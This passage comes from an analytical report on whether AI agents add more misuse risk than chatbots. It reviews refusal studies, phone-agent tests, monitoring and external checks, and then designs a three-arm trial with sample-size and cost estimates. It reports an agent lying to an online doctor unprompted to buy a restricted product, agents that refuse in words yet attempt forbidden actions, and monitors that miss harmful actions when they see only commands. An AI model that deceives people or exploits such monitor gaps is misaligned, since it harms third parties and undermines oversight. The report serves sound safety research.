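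The nine models completed between 42% (GPT-5) and 90% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of these 52 tasks. GPT-5 refused 56% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 2%. To check how much refusals affected success, Tian and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet harmless versions of the same tasks. Its refusal rate fell from 31% to zero and its success rate rose from 60% to 83%.

Mistral Large 2 rarely refused harmful tasks, but how many it completed depended on how well it could use the interface. When it had to use a mouse and read the screen, it refused none of the tasks and completed only 13%. When it could type commands, it refused 2% and completed 81%, a completion rate about six times as high.

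These rates overstate what the agents could do to a stranger's computer, because the agents started with the administrator's password and nobody was defending the machine. Some of the actions are legitimate on one's own computer, so the action alone doesn't always show whether a model should refuse.

### The same request as a question and as a task

To test whether execution is easier to refuse than information, researchers have to give the same model the same request in both forms, because a refusal rate for agents alone doesn't provide that comparison.

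Andriushchenko and colleagues compared 76 pairs of similar requests, one answerable in words and the other requiring tools. Tian and colleagues gave their 52 ordinary malicious prompts to both chatbots and agents, with identical wording. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison between information and execution in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They told eight open models either to answer requests from AgentHarm in words or to carry them out with tools. The table gives averages calculated from the published rates.

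| Comparison | Models | Refused in conversation | Refused as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and colleagues, similar requests | 4 | 88% | 77% |
| Tian and colleagues, identical requests | 9 | 86% | 72% |
| Rodríguez and colleagues, identical requests with different instructions | 8 | 92% | 53% |

All three studies found that models refused less often as agents, but by widely varying amounts. In the tests by Rodríguez and colleagues, the drop ranged from 15.5 percentage points for one of Google's Gemma models to 84.4 points for the smaller of two Llama models. They scored conversations and actions differently, which may account for some of the drop. Tian and colleagues list the companies' own chat websites as the chatbots they tested, and these sites may have had extra protections. Many of their prompts also asked only for text, which the agent saved in a file.

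Part of the drop occurred even when the models were not asked to act. Rodríguez and colleagues also showed the models the tools but told them to reply in words, and refusals fell by 8.5 to 54.5 points. The models' internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless requests, so they seem to have detected the harm but needed stronger signs of it before refusing.

This seems to come more from a gap in training than from execution itself. Developers have mostly trained and tested refusals in conversation, and some models' refusals carry over well to agent tasks. In tests by Tian and colleagues, GPT-5's refusal rate fell from 92% as a chatbot to 88% as an agent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 71% to 83%.

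In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in five open models. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each with a matching version that named the tools to use. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to a forbidden action once it had tools.

That measure counts only the requests a model refused in chat, so it can't show how often tools made a model safer. In the published rates, three of the five models took forbidden actions with tools less often than they failed to refuse harmful requests in chat. Command R 7B, for example, failed to refuse 33% of the harmful requests in chat but took a forbidden action on only 11% of them with tools. Its rate was low because it used a tool on only 11% of the requests. Every one of those uses was forbidden, so a version that used tools more readily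 might be much more dangerous.

Reminding a model to be safe reduces forbidden actions but doesn't eliminate them. With such a reminder in its instructions, Llama 3.1 70B took forbidden actions on 11% of the requests it had refused in chat, compared with 37% under neutral instructions. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six leading models and found 219 cases in which a model given a safety reminder refused in words but attempted the forbidden action anyway. In some settings, tools weaken refusals less. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text, and found that tools raised the share of harmful requests they failed to refuse by an average of 5.7 percentage points.

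Models currently refuse requests for execution less often than requests for information, but each refusal may hinder an attacker more. Someone who can't get an answer from a chatbot may find it with a search engine, as participants in the early biology studies often did. If an agent refuses to do a week's work, the attacker still has to do that work or find another agent.

### Agents on real phones

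*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) is the most realistic test of willingness and competence together. The agents operated real phones and commercial apps, on tasks that included fraud, harassment, fake reviews and buying dangerous materials. A person approved each action and stopped the final harmful ones.

Five agents attempted 50 phone tasks each and completed 68.8% on average. Completion rates ranged from 6% for GPT-5.4, which refused 76% of the tasks, to 96% for AutoGLM-Phone, an open model that refused none. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 86%, although it had scored only 0.06 on AgentHarm. Different agent software may explain some of that difference. The tasks may also explain some of it, because many of the phone tasks look like ordinary posts, messages or reviews, while AgentHarm's are openly malicious.

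In a larger test of first responses, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7.2% of harassment tasks but only 1.4% of fraud tasks. A message offering concert tickets looks the same whether or not the seller has any. Posting one bad review is also unremarkable, and becomes misuse only when someone has an agent post dozens.

Failure to recognise harm only partly explains why models comply. When asked directly whether a task was harmful, Qwen3.5-Plus correctly identified 93% of the misuse tasks, yet it refused only 2% when told to carry them out. GPT-5.4 identified 97% and refused 38% at the first step. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Seed 2.0 Pro all refused far more often over a whole task than at the first step, which supports the idea that a longer task gives a model more chances to stop. The whole-task rates come from a smaller sample, so the increase is only approximate.

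The phone results don't measure severe harm. Sun and colleagues defined misuse by a set of laws and regulations, under which flaunting wealth or arguing against marriage could count as misuse. Many countries allow both, and a model that posts such content isn't necessarily unsafe. Tasks such as posting many comments counted as successful after two relevant actions, so the results don't show that an agent could carry out hundreds.

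### Watching what agents do

A provider can also use a second model to monitor what the agent does and flag work that looks malicious. Tian and colleagues tested four models as monitors. On average, the monitors caught 94% of the ordinary malicious prompts but only 77% of the harmful computer tasks, even when they could read the instructions and the agent's stated reasoning. When they could see only the agent's actions, they caught about 65% of the computer tasks in which the agent had acted.

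Actions can be hard to judge on their own. In one example, an agent copied someone's pictures into another folder, which could be a step in backing them up or in stealing them. A monitor raised an alarm when it saw the agent's reasoning, but not when it saw only the commands.

The 94% and 77% were measured on different requests, so they don't show how much harder the same request becomes to monitor when an agent carries it out. Agents also refused many of the ordinary prompts, and a refusal is a strong clue that the request was harmful. Tian and colleagues don't report how often the monitors flagged harmless tasks, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

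Such monitoring could be impractical if it raises too many false alarms. If 100 of every million tasks were malicious, a monitor that caught 77% of them but also flagged 1% of harmless tasks would raise 77 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A provider could investigate the alarms only if a quick second check first removed most of the false ones.

When automation lets one person make many attempts, the provider has more chances to detect the misuse. If a monitor catches 77% of harmful tasks and its misses are independent, someone who runs three from the same account has about a 99% chance of being flagged at least once. The misses may not be independent, though, because a monitor that misses one kind of task may miss it every time. Tian and colleagues improved detection by up to 13% when they had the monitor summarise individual steps and then assess the overall pattern.

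Providers can also check a request before the agent starts. In the phone study, a very small model that read only the instructions flagged all 144 misuse tasks, but also 11% of the 144 harmless ones. Asking Seed 2.0 Pro to review its own output raised its refusal rate from 8% to 95%, but made each task take about 2.7 times as long. A company might accept that delay for payments or purchases but not for every tap on a screen.

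A control can block an action even if the model still attempts it. *Mind the GAP* tested controls that reduced information leaks but didn't make the models attempt fewer forbidden actions. Such controls are enough if they catch every attempt that matters, but when they miss one, there is no second safeguard.

It is also unclear who should monitor agents for misuse. One company may provide the model, another the agent software and a third the service the agent uses, so each may see only part of the work. Gardhouse and colleagues found that the European Union's AI Act contains relatively little about malicious use of agents. The code of practice for providers of general-purpose models includes extensive measures against misuse, but it is voluntary.

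### Checks outside the model

Screening DNA orders is one of the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor favour. As long as suppliers do it, it limits misuse equally whether the AI gives information or carries out tasks. Suppliers can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and verify who the customer is. A benchtop synthesiser lets people make DNA without an outside supplier, so the check has to happen when someone buys the machine or be built into it.

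| Check | A person with good advice | A person with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Verified access to a provider's most sensitive models | Must pass to get the advice | Must pass to start the agent |
| Screening of DNA orders | Applies | Applies equally |
| Review of experiments by a remote laboratory | Applies | Applies equally if staff assess the work itself |
| A seller's check of identity or licence | Applies | Applies equally if the seller verifies the documents |
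| Long forms, waiting and repeated applications | Puts some people off | Costs the person little effort |
| Handover of goods in person | Applies | Still requires a person |

Under verified access, a provider offers its most sensitive capabilities only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. This can restrict advice as well as action, but only for that provider's models. Staff at a remote laboratory may be harder to persuade than a model, but a well-written explanation is weak evidence of a legitimate purpose because any chatbot can write one.

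Agents most weaken the checks that work by being tedious. Sun and colleagues found that people took an average of 78 seconds per phone task. The open model GUI-Owl-1.5-8B averaged 58 seconds on the tasks where they timed it, and it needs no one's attention. A form that takes an hour may discourage a person from applying to twenty sellers, but an agent can fill in all twenty forms while its user does something else.

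A check that relies on honest answers is weak against both people and agents. In one of Sun and colleagues' case studies, Claude Opus 4.8 gave an online doctor false medical information without being told to lie, obtained a prescription and paid for a restricted product. An informed person could have passed the same check by telling the same lie. But the agent spared the user from having to lie, which could matter if people cheat more readily when a machine does it for them.

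### Models that no provider watches

Refusals, monitoring and verified access all depend on a provider that controls the model. With an open model, the user has that control and can run it without any of these safeguards. GovAI's work with Evo 2 showed that users can partly undo limits built into such a model. Sun and colleagues say their defences don't cover attackers who run open models themselves.

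AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. In February, it had estimated that the length of task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the best open models would be able to complete tasks about a third to just over half as long as the best closed models can. The newest closed models have exceeded that trend, so the difference may be larger.

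As Kapoor and Narayanan argued, provider-side controls therefore delay misuse by only months, even when only the newest closed models have the ability. Software companies can repair many flaws in that time, especially if defenders get the new models first. The delay is much less useful for changes that need new laws or agreement among many countries, such as making every DNA supplier screen its orders.

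For easier tasks, the controls don't delay misuse. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, which runs on a single consumer graphics card, completed 78% of the phone tasks and refused none, while the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 86%. Someone who wants to post fake reviews or harass a stranger has little reason to use a model whose provider might stop them.

An open model running on a private computer removes the provider's oversight of both advice and execution. But an agent still has to reach beyond that computer to send messages, place orders and break into targets, and shops, banks, laboratories and network defenders can record those actions even when no AI company can. A person who only reads an answer leaves nothing for them to record until acting on it.

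## What the studies leave uncompared

To measure what execution adds, researchers would have to randomly assign people to three groups and give them all the same task. One group would have only the internet, another would also have a chatbot that gives guidance, and the third would have an agent that acts. Nobody appears to have published such a trial.

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers about 16 studies of AI uplift. Fifteen of the studies were randomised trials that compared people with and without a language model. The researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies, for commercial or security reasons, so an unpublished three-arm trial could exist.

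Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of planning for mass-casualty weapons, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They had 527 people with little scientific training write plans for fictional attackers. One group had only a search engine, another had an unreleased model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. This shows whether AI is better at creating plans or at improving them, but the model didn't carry out tasks in any of the groups.

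Studies of agents with human participants come close in other ways to comparing AI that acts with AI that only informs. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) tested how well 162 people could find gaps in a company's login rules, a security administrator's task. The control group could use web search and other AI tools, which is nearly the right baseline, but the agent only made suggestions. *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025) had 12 people do harmless physical tasks unaided, with paper instructions and with an AI agent, but this agent also only guided them. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a newcomer to hacking contests who used an agent built for such work, and compared the results with those of contestants without one, but the newcomer was a single person who already worked in IT.

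The closest comparison is by Zhang and colleagues, who tested novices with the internet, novices with AI, and AI alone. They did not test a novice directing an agent, which is the case that matters most for misuse. Most tests of agents on computer attacks have no human participants, and companies base safety thresholds on results like these. Jackson and colleagues found that many thresholds for computer attacks rely solely on capability tests or narrow scenarios and are only weakly linked to real-world evidence.

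### Single steps and harmless substitutes

High scores on the individual stages of a plan do not show that the whole plan would work. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, experts graded each stage as if all the earlier stages had worked, and judged 69% of the model's instruction on the chemical plans to be at least as good as an expert's. But when technical experts considered whole plans, they gave the average plan made with the model an 11% chance of delivering a weapon.

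Researchers have a good reason to test steps separately, since otherwise they learn nothing about the third step from someone who fails the second. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing laboratory tasks into segments that people can attempt even after failing the previous one. But treating success on separate steps as success on a whole project exaggerates what both chatbots and agents make possible. It could also hide an advantage of agents, if they are especially good at coordinating a long project. Participants in the Active Site trial never had to connect their separate tasks into one project.

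Studying only one route to a harmful goal can understate the uplift from AI. One of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that a study has to restrict the routes people can take, so finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on others.

Harmless substitute tasks can bias results in either direction. Real weapons work may be harder because the material is dangerous and the work must stay secret, so success with a substitute may overstate what people could do. But an attacker may have months and a strong motive, while participants in the planning study had six hours on the first day. Researchers can't ethically let anyone carry out the real task, and a substitute distorts a comparison between study arms less than it distorts an estimate of absolute risk, as long as it is equally unrealistic for everyone. It would favour the agent, however, if the substitute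 came as tidy files with a clear goal and the real task did not.

Graded plans are even further from real attacks. Gupta and colleagues found that 11 of 387 past chemical plots, about 3%, had caused 100 or more casualties. Their technical experts gave the average chemical plan made with the model an 11–12% chance of causing that many. Since the study found no material technical improvement from the model in chemical plans, the experts probably overestimated plans in general.

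### Novices, old models and interested companies

Most of the trials tested novices, and Gupta and colleagues defend this choice. They argue that people with no scientific training can't act on a model's advice, while people with a lot of it could plan an attack anyway, so including experts would inflate the measured effect. In a randomised trial, though, including experts wouldn't inflate the effect, because they would raise the scores in both arms and the difference between the arms would still show what the AI added.

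Testing only novices probably exaggerates the gap between guidance and execution, because someone with a year or two of laboratory work may need only a chatbot where a novice would need an agent. But trained people may supervise agents better, which would widen the gap. The two laboratory trials described earlier included no trained biologists, so they can't show which effect is larger.

Practice with AI may matter as much as training in biology. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone new to AI would show little uplift but might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

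Results also arrive late. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, but its results were published in February 2026, when its models were no longer the best available. Models can also change during a study. Hong and colleagues gave participants GPT-5 about two weeks before the end, and another researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing requests it used to accept, though its name stayed the same. Old results probably understate what both chatbots and agents can do now. How they distort the difference between the two is harder to judge, because newer chatbots give better advice and newer agents finish more tasks.

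*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model version for the whole trial. This makes the result easier to interpret, but it also means the model will be old by the end. One defense of slow trials is that human habits, such as doubting a correct answer, may change more slowly than the models do.

If each study compares a new system with the AI people already use, each change may look small even when the total change is large. One interviewee called this the "boiling frog" problem. Comparing agents only with chatbots could have the same problem, so a trial should also include a group with internet access but no AI.

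Companies that sell the models have reasons to err in both directions, since a finding of low risk makes a release easier and a finding of great ability is good advertising. Their main defence is that only they can test unreleased models with the safeguards off, and they do sometimes publish unwelcome results. The Amazon-led planning study reported that the company's model materially improved plans for radiological attacks. The team said the model fell below the thresholds when retested after changes, but published no figures from the retest.

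Outsiders often can't check such claims. Anthropic, for example, is the main source on the extortion of 17 organisations. Jackson and colleagues call the operator a criminal "with limited technical skills", while Anthropic's head of threat intelligence spoke of what a sophisticated actor could do. The case supports a different part of the automation argument depending on which description is right.

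Industry also funds independent research. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the Active Site trial and had a seat on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say funders had no authority over the design. The trial also had a pre-registered measure and blinded assessors, which protect its results better than that assurance does.

### A trial with three arms

A trial that could separate the competing views would give the chatbot and the agent the same version of the same model. Otherwise, the effect of a better model could be mistaken for the effect of carrying out tasks. All three arms would also need the same equipment, because if only the agent could use a laboratory robot, the trial would measure the value of the robot.

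For computer attacks, the task could be a closed practice network with defenders on duty. For biology, it could be making bacteria produce a harmless protein, as in the Los Alamos pilot, with automated equipment available to everyone. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their version was too easy because people without AI mostly managed it, though with experts' help. They want a task that almost nobody can finish without AI, and suggest limiting time or mislabelling samples to make it harder. The Active Site trial shows the risk of making a task too hard, because the completion rate is not very informative when few people finish in any arm.

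A new trial should therefore record how far each person gets. It could let experts help people who are stuck, as at Los Alamos, but it should log the step, the time spent and the skill supplied each time. Suppose 30% of people with an agent finish, compared with 10% of people with a chatbot, but each success with the agent takes four interventions by an expert (invented figures). The agent would then have made the expert more productive without replacing the expert's skill.

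The competing views predict different results. If Brent and McKelvey are right, the chatbot arm should do far better than the internet arm, and the agent should mostly add speed. Ouagrham-Gormley's account implies that the chatbot will add little at the bench, and so will the agent unless the equipment can do the skilled work. The automation argument predicts a large gap between the agent arm and the chatbot arm, with few rescues.

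The researchers could test for a difference in kind by letting the chatbot arm continue after the deadline, perhaps for four times as long. If that arm caught up, the agent would only have saved time on this task. If it stayed near zero, the case for a difference in kind would be much stronger, though a perfect adviser might still have done better than the chatbot.

It would be difficult to keep participants in a three-arm trial to their assigned tools. Four of the 76 people in Active Site's internet-only group admitted to occasional use of AI, and people given a chatbot might connect it to tools, making it an agent. Both kinds of breach would make the arms more alike and so bias the trial against finding that automation adds risk. The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest restricted laptops, separate schedules and an amnesty at the end for people who admit to breaking the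 rules.

### How many people it would take

Suppose 7% of people finish with a chatbot, about the rate in both arms of the Active Site trial, and the agent doubles this to 14%. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the usual 5% threshold for significance:

*n* = 16 × *p̄*(1 − *p̄*) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two completion rates and *p̄* is their average, so *n* = 16 × 0.105 × 0.895 / 0.07², or about 307. More exact formulas give about 300. Three arms would need 921 people, six times as many as Active Site recruited. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would require just over 500 people per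 arm.

A trial would need far fewer people to detect a very large effect. If the agent raised completion from 7% to 50%, about 20 people per arm would be enough. A small trial could therefore test the strongest form of the automation argument, and a large one is needed only to find or rule out a modest effect.

Recording which steps participants complete reduces the number of participants a study needs, because it uses information from people who never finish. Raising the success rate from 7% to 14% multiplies the odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures, by about 2.16. If the agent improves the odds of reaching an earlier step by the same factor, and 40% of the chatbot arm reaches that step, then 59% of the agent arm will. The rule of thumb then gives 110 people per arm.

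Using all the steps at once helps more. Suppose the task has five steps, so that each person's progress ends at one of six points, from completing no steps to completing all five. A standard formula for ordered outcomes is

*n* = 6 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / [(ln *R*)² × (1 − Σ*q*ᵢ³)]

where *R* is the factor by which the odds improve, and *q*ᵢ is the share of people in the two arms together who end at point *i*. If 10.5% finish and the rest are spread evenly over the other five points, *n* is about 82.

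| Outcome | With a chatbot | With an agent | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the whole task | 7% | 14% | 307 |
| Reaching one middle step | 40% | 59% | 110 |
| Furthest of five steps reached | Varies by step | Odds 2.16 times as high at each step | 82 |

The saving depends on the agent helping equally at every step. An agent that speeds people through four easy steps but leaves them stuck at the fifth could produce a significant result without enabling anyone to finish. Something similar happened in the Active Site trial, where the AI group was ahead on every smaller step except the last one in molecular cloning. Researchers would have to report the last step separately, and with 82 people per arm they could say little about it unless the effect was large.

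Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that such calculations are useful. They think people and circumstances vary too much for formal significance tests, and would rather collect detailed observations of how AI helps or fails. Observation did reveal the chatbot's imaginary red button, but it can't show how much more an agent adds than a chatbot. A three-arm trial would therefore need both the calculations and the observations.

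### Cost and publication

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 921 people would cost about $11 million, and one with 246 people, enough for three arms of 82, would cost about $3 million. These figures are rough because some costs don't grow with the number of participants and using a robot would add others.

A trial on computers should be much cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy cost $168, so 307 runs at that price would cost about $52,000. Most of the trial's budget would go on recruiting, paying and supervising people. Gupta and colleagues showed that recruitment on this scale is possible for short desk work, though they invited more than 7,000 people to find their 527. It would be much harder for eight weeks in a laboratory.

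Publishing the results could help attackers. The most useful finding for researchers would be a list of the steps an agent can do alone and those where it needed an expert's help, but a criminal group could use the same list to see which skills it still had to recruit. Using a harmless task reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because some of the same steps occur in harmful work. Before publishing, Hong and colleagues had a board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assess the risks.

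One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues favours such boards, together with tiered access, which gives approved researchers more detail than the public. Completion rates and the number of rescues could probably be public, while chat logs and exact tasks stayed restricted. Withholding the logs from everyone would be a mistake, because Rodriguez and colleagues could not have reanalysed the Active Site trial without such records.
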